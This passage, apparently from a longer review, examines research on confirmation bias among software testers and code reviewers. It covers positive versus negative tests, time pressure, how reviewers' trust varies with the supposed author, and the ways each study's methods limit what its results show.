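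They classed tests as positive or negative by whether the requirements stated the behaviour under test, whereas Leventhal's group went by whether the input was valid. The 146 positive tests produced 226 failures, about 1.5 per test, and the 71 negative tests produced 348, about 4.9 per test. Each test ran on 14 programs, so a positive test failed about 11% of the time and a negative one about 35%.

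The researchers call these failures defects or errors, but they counted failed runs, not separate faults. If a program lacks a check for invalid input and ten tests use such input, that one omission adds ten to the total. The figures therefore do not mean that each negative test revealed five different faults.

Positive and negative tests differed mainly in how many programs each one failed on. Of the positive tests, 127 (87%) failed on at least one program, as did 58 (82%) of the negative tests. Among the tests that failed, positive ones failed on fewer than two programs on average and negative ones on six. Many students had apparently left the same unstated cases unhandled, or had handled them differently from one another.

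The result holds without the one very faulty program that accounts for 143 of the 574 failures. Only 58 negative tests ever failed, so at least 85 of that program's failures came from positive tests. Excluding that program, the positive tests would average at most 1.0 failures each and the negative tests at least 4.1.

Conventional measures of test quality gave little sign of a problem. On average, the students' tests ran about 96% of the statements in their own programs and detected over 80% of the small faults deliberately inserted into the code, a measure called the mutation score. Neither measure can reveal a check that a student forgot to include in the program, because there is no code to run or alter.

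Replacing positive tests with negative ones would not necessarily triple the number of faults found, even if negative tests have a high failure rate. The students had presumably corrected their programs until their own tests passed. Those tests were mostly positive, so the students would already have removed more faults from the specified behaviour. If everyone tested unstated cases more thoroughly, fewer faults would remain in them, and each further negative test would find fewer.

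The experiment gives weak evidence of such diminishing returns. Students who wrote their tests after the code produced 42 negative tests, compared with 29 from those using test-driven development, but the 42 caused only 16% more failures. Counting all tests, the two groups caused almost the same number of failures, 290 and 284. With seven students in each group, these differences could easily be due to chance, and the researchers claimed no statistical significance.

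### Professional developers and a second class of students

*Industrial Study on Test Driven Development Challenges and Experience*, by Čaušević, Shukla and Punnekkat, describes the next experiment, which ran for two weeks in September 2012 at Infosys, a large Indian software company. Employees at ten sites volunteered and worked at their own computers. The researchers randomly assigned them to one of three groups: test-driven development, test-driven development with negative testing, or writing tests after the code.

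Causevic and colleagues report that negative tests were scarcer than positive ones and better at detecting defects, and that both differences were statistically significant. Since 29% of the tests were negative and revealed 71% of the defects, the average negative test revealed about six times as many defects as the average positive one. The ratio among the students was about three. The Infosys result shows that the pattern also occurs outside the classroom, although volunteers may differ from other employees, and some participants suspected that the company was evaluating them.

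The group with support for negative testing could have shown whether people find more defects when told to look beyond the specification, but the experiment's abstract doesn't report this group's results separately. The 29% is a share of all tests, so it presumably includes this group's. If the instruction led its members to write more negative tests, the average for the other two groups must have been below 29%. In a later summary, *TDDHQ*, Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark say that participants generally had trouble deciding when to write negative tests. Telling developers to write them may therefore not be enough unless someone also tells them when.

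For that reason, the researchers gave a new class of 22 students the bowling task and told one group to combine test-driven development with equivalence partitioning, which means choosing test inputs from each group of inputs that the program should handle the same way. This group's tests caused 18% more failures than those of the group using ordinary test-driven development, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.24). Negative tests made up 47% of each group's tests.

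The combined results of this class can be compared with those of the first:

| Students | Positive tests | Failures per positive test | Negative tests | Failures per negative test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 students, 2011 | 146 | 1.5 | 71 | 4.9 |
| 22 students, 2012 | 240 | 1.5 | 211 | 6.0 |

Negative tests again caused far more failures than positive ones, this time about four times as many per test. But the second class wrote almost as many negative tests as positive ones, even in the group that was not taught equivalence partitioning. Causevic's doctoral thesis, *Quality of Test Design in Test Driven Development* (2013), gives an average across his studies of about 70% positive tests and 30% negative ones. The second class was far from that average, although the task was the same.

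### When the specification gives no answer

The main objection to these experiments is that a failed negative test may not indicate a defect. The test's author has to infer the right response, and the author of another program may reasonably have inferred a different one.

A bowling specification might not say what should happen if someone enters 11 pins for a single ball. In a class of 14 students, seven might write programs that stop with an error, four might write programs that return −1, and three might write programs that ignore the entry. If each student then writes a test that expects their own program's response, each test expecting an error fails on seven programs, each test expecting −1 fails on ten, and each test expecting the entry to be ignored fails on 11. The average is almost nine failures per test, well above the 4.9 in the experiment, although no program has broken a stated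 requirement.

Such disagreement would also explain why a failing negative test tended to fail on several programs, and it is consistent with the tests' quality scores. Čaušević and colleagues calculated these scores by giving more weight to failures on otherwise good programs. Negative tests caused 61% of all failures but accounted for 69% of the total quality score, so their failures were more concentrated in the better programs. A good programmer who follows the specification closely may still forget to check for invalid input, but may equally have handled it in a way that another student's test did not expect.

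The researchers excluded seven tests because the tests' expected results were wrong, which partly answers the objection. However, the specification can show that an expected result is wrong only for behaviour it states, not for inputs it never mentions. In the article, the researchers do not explain how they judged tests of unmentioned inputs, list the negative tests or analyse why those tests failed. The 348 failures are therefore probably a mixture of real faults and different readings of the task, in unknown proportions.

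Some cases that the specification leaves out still have answers that hardly anyone would dispute. A program is wrong if it adds 11 pins to the score of a ten-pin game, and so is Program A when it accepts an age of 70. Where two responses are equally reasonable, a failed test can still be useful, because it shows the team that they need to agree on one. But the failure then comes from a gap in the specification, and counting it as a defect in the code exaggerates how many faults positive testing leaves behind. To measure that number properly, someone with authority over the requirements would have to decide the right response to each input before the tests ran, and the researchers would then have to count separate faults.

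The experiments also give some evidence about why people write few negative tests. In the first class, negative tests made up 29% of the tests in the group using test-driven development and 36% in the group that wrote its tests afterwards. If trust in finished code were the main cause, the test-driven group might be expected to have the higher share, because developers cannot believe that a feature already works before it exists. The difference is too small to support a firm conclusion from 14 people. Čaušević and colleagues suggest that test-driven development itself encourages positive tests, because each test guides the developer towards the next piece of required behaviour. This explanation does not require a belief that the code is correct, and it resembles the finding from the 1994 talk-aloud study that testers get their hypotheses from specifications.

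## Time pressure, working habits and the dispute over measurement, 2015 to 2022

Specifications and test-driven development can both steer people towards positive tests, whether or not they trust the code. In *The effects of confirmation bias and time pressure in software testing*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Oulu in Finland, Salman (2019) examined lack of time as another possible cause.

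The thesis began with a survey of earlier research, *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering*, which Rahul Mohanani, Iflaah Salman and three others wrote. In December 2016 they searched five databases for software research that used the phrase "cognitive bias" and got 826 records. Removing duplicates and irrelevant items left 40 articles. Most of the other 25 in the final set came from reference lists and from the publications of the most active authors. Fourteen of the 16 articles found through reference lists did not use the phrase "cognitive bias", so researchers working on similar questions were using different terms.

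The survey's final 65 articles spanned 27 years and dealt with 37 biases. Confirmation bias appeared in 23 of them, second only to anchoring (sticking too closely to a first estimate), which appeared in 26. But those 23 covered every activity in software engineering, from gathering requirements to managing projects, and 18 of the 65 articles analysed no data of their own. The articles therefore included far fewer than 23 independent experiments on how confirmation bias affects testers. The survey also found little research on remedies and weak theory about what causes the biases.

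### Thirty minutes or sixty

Psychologists had suggested that people in a hurry think less analytically, which might make them more inclined to look for confirmation. Salman, Turhan and Vegas tested this on 42 master's students, whom the thesis calls "novice professionals". Each student received the written requirements for a music application called MusicFone and designed functional test cases for it. One group had 30 minutes and the other had 60. The students never ran their tests, so they did not see the program pass or fail.

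The researchers called a test case consistent if it checked something stated in the requirements, and inconsistent if it went beyond them. The students wrote 321 consistent cases and 50 inconsistent ones, although they had been taught to think of inconsistent cases as well. Students given half an hour and those given an hour both favoured consistent cases, and the researchers detected no effect of time pressure.

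This null result is weak evidence that time pressure has no effect. If the groups were about equal in size, each had only 21 people, and an experiment that small has a good chance of detecting only large effects. Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated the experiment once at the original site and twice elsewhere, then analysed all four experiments together. They again found a statistically significant preference for consistent cases, and also found that time pressure increased it by a statistically significant amount. The results differed between sites, and none of the site characteristics they examined explained why. The combined analysis is better evidence than the first experiment alone, but the unexplained differences make it hard to predict how much a deadline would matter in any particular company.

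In another experiment, Salman studied how time pressure affected 87 students' ratings of their own testing. According to *The Effects of Confirmation Bias and Time Pressure in Software Testing*, the University of Oulu's announcement of the thesis defence, time pressure affected how the students performed but not how they rated their performance. If the same happens at work, hurried testers may not notice that they are checking less well than usual.

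### What z measures

To compare individual students, Salman, Turhan and Vegas calculated a score:

z = c/C − ic/IC

Here c is the number of consistent test cases that a student designed, and C is the number that the researchers considered possible. For inconsistent test cases, the same counts are ic and IC. The score is the share of possible consistent cases that the student covered minus the share of possible inconsistent ones. It ranges from −1 to +1, and a positive score means that the student covered the written requirements more fully than the behaviour beyond them.

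The researchers' list had 18 consistent cases and 50 inconsistent ones. (It is a coincidence that the students together also wrote 50 inconsistent cases.) The average student designed about 7.6 consistent cases and 1.2 inconsistent ones:

z = 7.6/18 − 1.2/50 = 0.42 − 0.02 = 0.40

Dividing by the number of possible cases has a clear advantage over a plain ratio of consistent to inconsistent tests. If a specification states many behaviours and leaves out few, a careful tester will naturally write more consistent cases, and z allows for that. However, the score also changes with the amount of work a person does, as some invented testers show:

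| Tester | Consistent cases (of 18) | Inconsistent cases (of 50) | z |
|---|---|---|---|
| The average student | 7.6 | 1.2 | 0.40 |
| Half as many of each | 3.8 | 0.6 | 0.20 |
| Four cases, all consistent | 4 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Equal numbers of each | 9 | 9 | 0.32 |
| Half of each list | 9 | 25 | 0 |
| No tests at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A tester who wrote four consistent cases and no inconsistent ones scores as less biased than one who wrote nine of each, and a tester who wrote no tests at all scores zero, the least biased score possible.

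This is a problem for a study of time pressure. If halving the time made people write half as many tests of each kind, z would fall from 0.40 to 0.20, and hurried testers would look less biased even though their mix of tests had not changed. That fall could hide a real shift towards consistent cases. This flaw cannot easily explain the later finding that time pressure increased the bias, because writing fewer tests in the same proportions lowers z.

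The score also depends on how the researchers drew up their list. A requirement such as "the user can sort concerts by date or distance" could count as one case or as several. If the students' tests still matched 7.6 items on average, z would be 0.61 with a list of 12 consistent cases instead of 18, and 0.19 with a list of 36. Splitting the requirements more finely would probably raise the number of matches too, so the score would change less than this, but two research teams could still get different scores from identical tests.

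Inconsistent cases are harder to list than consistent ones, because there is no limit to what a specification leaves out. The length of the list hardly affects the average score here. With 1.2 inconsistent cases per student, z would be 0.37 for a list of 25 and 0.41 for a list of 100. But the length greatly affects how many inconsistent cases a student needs to score zero, which counts as unbiased testing. A student with 7.6 consistent cases would need about 21 inconsistent ones on the researchers' list, about 11 on a list of 25, and about 42 on a list of 100. A z of 0.40 is therefore good evidence that these students covered the requirements more fully than cases outside them, but poor evidence of how far they fell short of good testing.

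### One test, three classifications

Leventhal's group, Čaušević's group and Salman's group all reported that testers favour tests that confirm expected behaviour, but they did not all classify tests the same way. Suppose the specification requires a phone number field to accept digits and reject letters, and a tester types letters. Leventhal and colleagues would call this a negative test because the input is invalid. Čaušević and colleagues would call it a positive test, and Salman and colleagues would call it a consistent test, because the requirements specify what should happen.

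| Test of the phone field | Leventhal: is the input valid? | Čaušević: do the requirements state the behaviour? | Salman: does the test stay within the requirements? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type ten digits | positive | positive | consistent |
| Type letters | negative | positive | consistent |
| Type "%", which should also be refused | negative | negative | inconsistent |
| Type ten digits, then lose the network connection | positive | negative | inconsistent |

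In these examples, Čaušević's and Salman's definitions always agree, but some tests that are negative under theirs are positive under Leventhal's, and vice versa. The lost connection is a positive test under Leventhal's definition because the digits are valid, even though the tester had to imagine a situation that the specification never mentions.

The ratios from these studies therefore measure different quantities. Leventhal's testers ran about four positive tests for every negative one, and Salman's students wrote more than six consistent cases for every inconsistent one, but the higher ratio does not mean that the students were more biased.

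The same uncertainty affects surveys. In *Unveiling Cognitive Biases in Software Testing*, Enoiu, Cusmaru and Malm asked 60 practitioners what percentage of their test cases were negative. Twelve answered less than 5%, 23 answered between 5% and 25%, 17 answered over 25%, and eight did not know. These answers suggest that a low share of negative tests is common at work as well as in the classroom. But people with identical sets of tests could have given different answers, depending on whether they counted a test that enters a forbidden letter in a phone number field as negative.

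### Bias or the tester's job

A student who received the MusicFone requirements and tested the behaviour they described could reasonably object to being called biased. Checking that a program meets its specification is part of a tester's job, and in some contracts it is the condition for payment. The specification supplies the expected result, so a failure is hard to dispute. Testers can find some faults only by testing stated behaviour, such as the fault in Program B that makes it refuse people aged 65.

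The students' results give this defence more support than the six-to-one ratio suggests. On average, they covered only 42% of the consistent cases on the researchers' list, leaving about ten untested. A tester with that much of the stated behaviour unchecked might sensibly write another consistent case before trying anything else. The researchers' measure does not distinguish students who planned to test beyond the requirements later from those who never thought of it.

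The opposing view is that a tester's job is to find problems, and that the specification is only one place to look for them. DevelopSense's *all testing is not confirmatory* (2010), an essay by a testing practitioner, argues that the tendency to confirm is dangerous because it influences which tests people choose, and that finding problems requires a strategy that also tests conditions the confirming tests don't cover. The essay cites Klayman and Ha for the danger, although they had argued that positive testing is often a good way to find out that one is wrong.

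Even if positive testing is rational, the students had reason to test more inconsistent cases. They covered only about 2% of the possible ones. Even allowing for differing interpretations of the task, the high failure rate of negative tests in Čaušević's first experiment suggests that a second or third inconsistent case would often have been more useful than an eighth consistent one. The students also knew from their training that the exercise included going beyond the requirements, so their near-total neglect of this is harder to defend than a moderate preference for stated behaviour would be.

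Whether the preference was a mistake therefore depends on the purpose of the testing and what the tester has already covered. Even if it was a mistake, z cannot show whether it was confirmation bias, because z does not measure what the students believed about MusicFone.

### Reasons that testers give

Salman, Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, interviewed 12 working testers. They used grounded theory, in which researchers build an explanation from recurring themes in the data instead of testing a hypothesis chosen beforehand. They identified 20 factors that lead testers to favour consistent or inconsistent tests, and sorted them into nine categories, of which experience and time were the most important.

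Experience encouraged testers to look beyond the specification, as in the experiments of the 1990s. It also affected whether they began with confirming or disconfirming tests when other factors were present. A count made at the end of a fixed period cannot show this order, because a tester who begins with the stated behaviour and runs out of time produces the same result as one who never intended to try anything else.

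Time pressure led testers towards confirmation and strengthened the confirming effect of factors in other categories. According to the university's announcement, testers said that under pressure they compromise on the tests meant to reveal errors, which may be a deliberate choice. A tester with one hour left before a release may expect the program to fail on strange input and still spend the hour checking that customers can log in.

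How teams organise their work also had an influence. Having members of the project team review a set of tests, for example, encouraged disconfirming tests. The researchers also suggest dividing the tests among several people, whose different perspectives may help them find more errors.

The interviews explain some things that the experiments could not, but people do not always know why they act as they do. They are also more comfortable blaming a lack of time than admitting that something never occurred to them. When Salman completed the thesis in 2019, the testers interviewed had named time pressure as a major cause of confirmation, but students under time pressure in the first experiment had shown no detectable increase. The combined result of 2023 reduced this disagreement. The 12 testers all worked in dedicated teams that test larger parts of a system after developers have tested their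 own code, and Salman and colleagues do not extend their conclusions to developers.

### Developers observed at work

Chattopadhyay, Nelson and colleagues (2020) reported in *A Tale from the Trenches* that the survey of 65 articles included no studies of people doing their ordinary work in their own workplace. They tried to fill that gap by observing ten developers at an American software start-up for up to an hour each. The developers carried on with that day's work and thought aloud while the researchers recorded their screens, voices and workspaces.

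The researchers divided the recordings into 2,084 actions, such as reading a file, editing code or running a program. They then judged whether each action involved a bias, using ten categories formed from 28 specific biases. As a sign of harm, they looked for reversals, meaning actions a developer later had to undo, redo or discard.

| | Reversed | Not reversed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions with a bias | 759 | 194 | 953 |
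| Actions without a bias | 345 | 786 | 1,131 |

Developers reversed 80% of the actions that involved a bias, compared with 31% of the others. The biased actions that they reversed took up 7,839 of the 21,407 seconds recorded, or about 37% of the time. (The article prints this share as 34.51%, and in another place as roughly 25%.)

Confirmation bias contributed modestly to these totals. Chattopadhyay and colleagues placed it in the category "preconceptions", together with selective perception, which is noticing mainly what one expects to see. This category accounted for 115 actions, of which developers reversed 69 (60%), the lowest reversal rate of the ten categories. "Fixation", holding on to an initial assumption despite contrary evidence, was far more common, with 477 actions and 428 reversals.

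Several of these categories include behaviour that other researchers would call confirmation bias. One developer reorganised part of a program, saw no warnings from his editor and convinced himself that he had finished. Running the program produced errors because he had not updated some file locations. The researchers classed this as optimism. Another developer tried five versions of a command without noticing that his programming environment had stopped working, so none of them could have succeeded. The researchers linked this to fixation and to "blissful ignorance", the assumption that everything is working normally. Developers reversed 72 of the 73 actions classed as optimism and 43 of the 44 classed as blissful ignorance. Both categories come closer than a count of positive tests does to measuring an unjustified belief that code or tools work.

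The strong association between bias and reversal may partly reflect the method. The researchers worked from complete recordings and discussed the actions until they agreed on which were biased. An attempt looks more like fixation when the observer knows it failed, so the outcome could have influenced their judgement. They also treated each action as a separate observation in their statistical tests, although one mistaken idea could produce dozens of actions. One developer's belief that he had the wrong syntax for a query led to 91 reversed actions, about 12% of all the biased reversals. Trying something and then removing it is also an ordinary way to find a fault, so a reversal isn't always a sign of poor reasoning.

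Counting reversals also leaves out undetected defects, which matter most in testing. A developer can reverse an action only after discovering that something is wrong. If he tests a form with valid ages, sees it work and moves on, he reverses nothing, even if the form also wrongly accepts an age of 70. The field study therefore measured the time lost to mistakes that developers noticed during a single session, and did not estimate the defects they missed.

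### Reading results through a belief

Counts of tests do not measure how people interpret the results. Jørgensen studied interpretation with 50 software developers in *Myths and Over-simplifications in Software Engineering*, an article submitted in 2012. Their company had recently begun to use agile methods, in which teams work in short cycles and revise the requirements as they go. Jørgensen first asked the developers how these methods compared with traditional ones. For productivity, 84% believed agile methods had a positive effect and 6% a negative one. For user satisfaction, the figures were 66% and 8%.

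Jørgensen then generated ten sets of data at random. Each described 20 imaginary projects, ten agile and ten traditional, with figures for productivity and user satisfaction. Because the figures were random, the two kinds of project did not differ systematically. Each developer received one set, supposedly from another company, and rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the data showed a benefit from agile methods. They were instructed to judge only the data and to ignore their own experience.

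The developers who believed in agile methods tended to interpret the random data as evidence for those methods. Jørgensen had asked the developers to set their experience aside, but their earlier opinions still seem to have influenced their answers. The instruction makes this result more telling, because it would otherwise often be reasonable to combine weak new evidence with what one already knows.

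Jørgensen and Efi Papatheocharous published a related study in 2015. As Enoiu and colleagues summarise it, software managers tended to interpret project data as confirming their preference for a particular type of contract. Neither study involved testing a program, but the same bias could affect how a tester interprets an ambiguous result. If the specification requires only that a page load "promptly" and it takes nine seconds, a tester who trusts the program may record a pass where a more sceptical one would report a fault.

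Jørgensen's experiment comes closer to measuring the influence of belief than counting test cases does, because he recorded each person's belief before showing them any evidence. But he did not assign those beliefs, so developers who favoured agile methods may also have differed from the others in experience or enthusiasm. Hardly any participants held the opposite view, so he was mainly comparing believers with people who were unsure.

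## How expecting correct code changes what a reviewer checks

The developers Jørgensen studied interpreted random figures in line with what they already believed. Code reviewers could do the same, because most of their work is reading and interpreting. They usually know who wrote a change and have the author's description of it, so they may expect the code to be correct before reading it.

### Two ways to check a change

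Suppose a developer at an online shop submits this function with the description "Show each product's average rating, to one decimal place":

```
def average_rating(ratings):
    return round(sum(ratings) / len(ratings), 1)
```

In a confirming check, the reviewer asks whether the change does what its description says. Suppose the description says that a new function returns the average rating, rounded to one decimal place. The reviewer sees that the function adds up the ratings, divides by the number of ratings, and rounds the result. For ratings of 4, 5 and 5 it returns 4.7, so the code matches the description.

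In a falsifying check, the reviewer asks which input or state would break the code. A new product has no ratings, so `len(ratings)` is zero and the division raises an error. Customers may never run into that error if the product page calls the function only for products with ratings, but the reviewer has to open a file outside the change to find out.

Confirming checks can also find faults. If the author had left out the `, 1`, the function would round to a whole number, and comparing it with the description would reveal the mistake. The two kinds of check differ in the question the reviewer asks, so a falsifying check can also involve a case that the description covers. For example, a reviewer of Program B might ask what happens at exactly 65.

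Huang, Leach and colleagues (2020) asked 37 computer science students what they look at when they review code (*Biases and Differences in Code Review using Medical Imaging and Eye-Tracking*). One of the four most common answers was whether the description in the comments matched the code, which is a confirming check. The others were comment quality, readability and functionality. None of the four is specifically a search for a case that breaks the code, although "functionality" could include one.

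### How trust could lead to a missed fault

A reviewer who trusts the author of `average_rating` could miss the problem with unrated products in several ways:

- **Less time.** The reviewer glances at the function and approves it after a few seconds.
- **Attention elsewhere.** The reviewer takes as long as usual but spends the time on the wording of the comments, and never opens the file that calls the function.
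- **A kinder reading.** The reviewer looks at `len(ratings)`, thinks of zero, and assumes that such a careful author must have dealt with it somewhere.

The result is the same each time, but the remedies differ. More time will not help reviewers who notice the problem and explain it away. Only explaining it away is clearly confirmation bias. A reviewer with ten changes waiting may spend less time on a reliable colleague's code simply because time is short.

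Researchers can time a review and use an eye tracker to measure attention. It is harder to show that reviewers interpret code more charitably when they expect it to be correct, because researchers have to show that people looked at the same lines for about as long and still judged them differently.

### The author's name

Huang and colleagues also had the students review 60 changes from open-source projects, averaging fewer than three changed lines each. The students lay in a brain scanner while a camera tracked their eyes. Before each change, they spent five seconds looking at a picture of its supposed author. The picture was either a photograph of a man or a woman, or a computer avatar that stood for an automated repair tool, a program that generates bug fixes. They then had 25 seconds to accept or reject the change. People had actually written all the changes. The researchers showed each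 change with one label to about half the students and with a different label to the rest, to compare reactions to the same code.

| Supposed author | Changes accepted | Average response time |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 84.4% | 20.8 seconds |
| Man | 79.7% | 21.7 seconds |
| Machine | 78.0% | 21.7 seconds |

The labels had a small but statistically significant effect on acceptance. The students accepted changes attributed to machines 4 percentage points less often than changes attributed to humans, and Huang and colleagues concluded that reviewers are biased against machines. But most of that gap comes from the high acceptance of changes attributed to women. The gap between the man and machine labels is under two points, which could easily be due to chance with about 570 reviews per label.

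The students also decided faster on changes attributed to women. They may have checked those changes less, or accepting a change may take less time than rejecting one. The eye-tracking results do not settle this, because the label had no significant effect on overall measures such as the number of times the eyes came to rest, and the detailed comparison was between male and female reviewers, not between labels.

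The experiment also did not measure accuracy, so it does not show whether the students accepted too many of the changes attributed to women or too few of the others. The researchers did not ask beforehand whose code the students expected to be better. When they asked afterwards how the machine's changes compared with the human ones, 23 comments described the machine's as worse and eight as better. This suggests that the students judged code more harshly when it was labelled as a machine's, but the question itself invited them to look for a difference.

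*Trustworthiness Perceptions in Code Review* (Bertram, Hong and colleagues, 2020), a smaller experiment by some of the same researchers, was better at separating time from attention. Ten students reviewed six bug fixes for a large charting program. The researchers attributed three fixes to a human programmer and three to a repair tool, regardless of their actual source. The students had up to ten minutes for each fix and could look through the whole program.

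| | Human label | Machine label |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 350 seconds | 348 seconds |
| Fixes accepted | 52% | 60% |
| Correct decisions | 60% | 65% |

None of these differences was statistically significant, but the students looked in different places, which total review time alone would not have shown. They spent longer on the code surrounding the fix with the human label, and longer on the unit tests, which check small parts of a program separately, with the machine label.

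It is less clear why the students read the tests. Repair tools often produce fixes that pass the available tests but are wrong in other cases, so a suspicious reviewer has good reason to look for cases the tests leave out. A trusting reviewer might read the same tests to confirm that they cover the reported bug. The students' ratings do not show whether they were suspicious or trusting, because they rated the "machine" fixes as less readable but higher in overall quality. The study had only ten participants, so the shift in attention needs confirmation from a larger experiment. The main test statistic printed in the article also does not match its stated level of significance.

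Experience may affect whose code reviewers trust. According to Bertram and colleagues, a 2019 study by Tyler Ryan, Gene Alarcon and others found that inexperienced programmers trusted automated repairs more than human ones, while experts were less accepting of automated repairs. But trust ratings do not show which lines a person then reads, or how carefully. Since 2025, researchers have run similar experiments with code labelled as written by AI.

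### Hiding the author's name

If reviewers check some code less carefully because they trust its author, hiding the author's name should change how they review. *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, by Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues, describes a trial of this at Google in early 2019. A browser extension hid authors' names from 300 engineers, who reported on 5,217 reviews. A control group of 95 engineers saw the names as usual.

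The researchers found no significant difference in review time between the groups. They also counted how often engineers later rolled back (undid) a change, as a rough measure of how well reviewers checked it. In the group with hidden names, rollbacks were about as likely for changes reviewed during the trial as for those reviewed just before or after it.

This is only weak evidence that names make no difference, because reviewers correctly guessed the author in 77% of ordinary reviews even with the extension, most often from the part of the code being changed or from the kind of change. But reviewers were uncertain who the author was in 95% of "readability" reviews, in which a randomly assigned engineer checks that code follows the company's style and good practice.

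Opposite effects could also have cancelled each other out. If reviewers normally check a respected colleague's code too lightly and a newcomer's too harshly, hiding names would lengthen some reviews and shorten others, leaving the average unchanged. Murphy-Hill and colleagues did not directly examine whether hiding names reduced bias.

Engineers in the control group thought that knowing the author had sped up 26% of their reviews, improved the quality of 12%, and reduced the quality of 7%. The extension had a button for revealing the author's name, and a few engineers pressed it to judge how well the author knew the relevant code. Adjusting a review to the author's experience is reasonable if that experience is a good guide to the risk of faults.

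### Code supplied as a starting point

Developers who build on existing code also have to decide how far to trust it. Parsons and Saunders (2004), in *Cognitive heuristics in software engineering*, treated this as a form of anchoring. In one study, practising programmers and students reused object classes (ready-made components) in a programming task. In the other, students worked on a database design. The researchers looked for errors that participants carried over from the reused material, required features they left out because the material lacked them, and extra features they kept that nobody had asked for.

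They found strong evidence that people kept extra features, the least harmful of these behaviours, but only "some evidence" that they carried over errors and omissions. A developer may keep an extra feature on purpose because it could be useful, but nobody would deliberately keep an outdated tax rate that makes every bill wrong. A developer who adapts `average_rating` to calculate average delivery times may also copy its problem with empty lists.

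Reusing code can cause mistakes even when the original is correct. In *A Little Help can Be A Bad Thing*, Allen and Parsons (2006) studied 157 students from six universities who wrote queries in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. Each student worked on 12 requests for information, some of which came with sample queries that answered similar requests. To adapt a sample, students had to make some easy surface changes and some harder structural ones. Allen and Parsons found that reuse could lead to poorer results and greater overconfidence in them.

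They had predicted this, reasoning that a person who adapts an existing query may make only a brief confirming check. Once the query runs and resembles the request, the person may accept it as plausible and stop comparing the two. Someone who starts from scratch has to work through the request and the structure of the database to get any answer at all.

The finding fits that explanation but does not prove it, because a student who submits a wrong query may have ignored its structure or may have examined it and misjudged it. The total time taken would not show which happened, because people who start from a sample also have less to type.

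A reviewer may be more likely to miss errors than someone reusing code. People who adapt a query have to read at least the part they change, whereas a reviewer can approve code without changing any of it. This is an inference, since Allen and Parsons studied people writing queries, not reviewing them.

### Statements about the code itself

A reviewer's expectations can also come from a statement about the code. In an experiment reported in *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* (2020), developers saw a score that supposedly measured how easy a piece of code was to understand. The score influenced their own ratings but did not seem to affect how long they took to answer questions about the code or how many they got right. *Anchoring Code Understandability Evaluations Through Task Descriptions* (Wyrich, Merz and Graziotin, 2022) reports a similar effect on ratings in a study of 256 people, 206 of them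 students. Participants rated code as harder to understand after a hint that it was hard.

The first of these experiments comes closest to isolating a more generous reading of the code, because people's judgement changed while their measured work apparently did not. But how easy code is to understand is partly a matter of opinion, unlike whether `average_rating` fails on an empty list. A developer might rate the function too generously and still notice that fault.

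A warning could have the opposite effect and make reviewers more suspicious. In *Studying the Impact of Risk Assessment Analytics on Risk Awareness and Code Review Performance*, Yu, Cogo and colleagues (2024) tested this with Gherald, a prototype tool that scores how risky a change is, based on its author's experience and the history of the files and methods (named blocks of code) involved. The researchers analysed the work of 48 people with experience of code review and the programming language Java. Each person reviewed three changes from Apache Commons Lang, an open-source library, two with known faults and one with none known. Participants knew that a change might contain no faults.

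| | With Gherald (26 people) | Without Gherald (22 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Found at least one known fault | 13 (50%) | 5 (23%) |
| Average share of known faults found | 30% | 12% |
| Known faults found per hour, on average | 1.38 | 0.71 |

The difference in the share of faults found was statistically significant (p = 0.03), but Yu and colleagues used a one-tailed test, which can detect only an improvement. A two-tailed test would have given a p-value of about 0.06. They had calculated that they needed 106 participants, but only 90 people completed the experiment, and the researchers excluded 42 of them, some of them for unusually short or long reviews. Those exclusions matter because expecting correct code could lead to a very short review.

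Gherald could have helped because a reviewer who learns that a method has often had faults might spend longer on the change, look more closely at that method, or read the same lines more suspiciously. Reviewers with the tool found nearly twice as many faults per hour on average, which suggests that extra time was not the whole explanation. But that difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.0503), and the researchers did not track where reviewers looked.

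The experiment also compared people who saw risk scores with people who saw none, so its results support giving reviewers information about risk but do not show how much harm a misleadingly low score would do. To test whether reassurance causes missed faults, researchers would have to show the same faulty change with a high score to some reviewers and a low score to others.

The experiments that used labels, hidden names or scores differ in how well they can separate the possible causes:

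| Study | Less time | Attention elsewhere | Kinder or harsher reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | measured; small difference | no detailed comparison by label | suggested by comments afterwards |
| Bertram and colleagues | measured; no significant difference | measured; differed by label | ratings differed, but decisions did not differ significantly |
| Murphy-Hill and colleagues | measured; no significant difference | not measured | not measured separately |
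| *The Mind Is a Powerful Place* | measured; no apparent effect | not isolated | ratings changed |
| Yu and colleagues | combined with faults found, as a rate per hour | not measured | not measured separately |

### When faults are rare

Reviewers may also expect correct code because most of the changes they see are correct. In Yu and colleagues' records from Apache Commons Lang, between 5% and 9% of changes appeared to have introduced a fault that someone later fixed. By this measure, a reviewer who approved every change without reading it would be right more than 90% of the time. The range depends on how strictly the researchers filtered the records, and it excludes undiscovered faults.

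Psychologists have found that people searching images, such as X-rays of luggage that may contain weapons, miss a larger share of the targets when targets are rare. This is known as the prevalence effect. If it occurred in code review, reviewers would miss a larger share of faults in a project with few faults than in one with many, even if the faults were equally hard to see.

One explanation of the effect is that people stop searching sooner when they seldom find anything. Another is that they need stronger evidence before they report a target. In code review, the first would mean that reviewers spend less time on the code, and the second would mean that they notice something odd but decide it is probably fine.

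The experiments in this section do not show whether the prevalence effect occurs in code review, because none of them varied how common faults were. The effect might not carry over from luggage screening, because a trained person can recognise a weapon by its shape, whereas finding the fault in `average_rating` means imagining a product without ratings. Feedback also differs, because a trainer can tell a screener about a missed weapon straight away, but a reviewer may hear about a missed fault months later or never. Reviewers could therefore come to believe that faults are even rarer than they are.

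If the effect occurs, laboratory experiments may overestimate how many faults reviewers find at work. In the Gherald experiment, two of every three changes had known faults, compared with fewer than one in ten in the project's records. However, each person reviewed only three changes and did not know how many had faults, so they had little chance to learn that faults were common.

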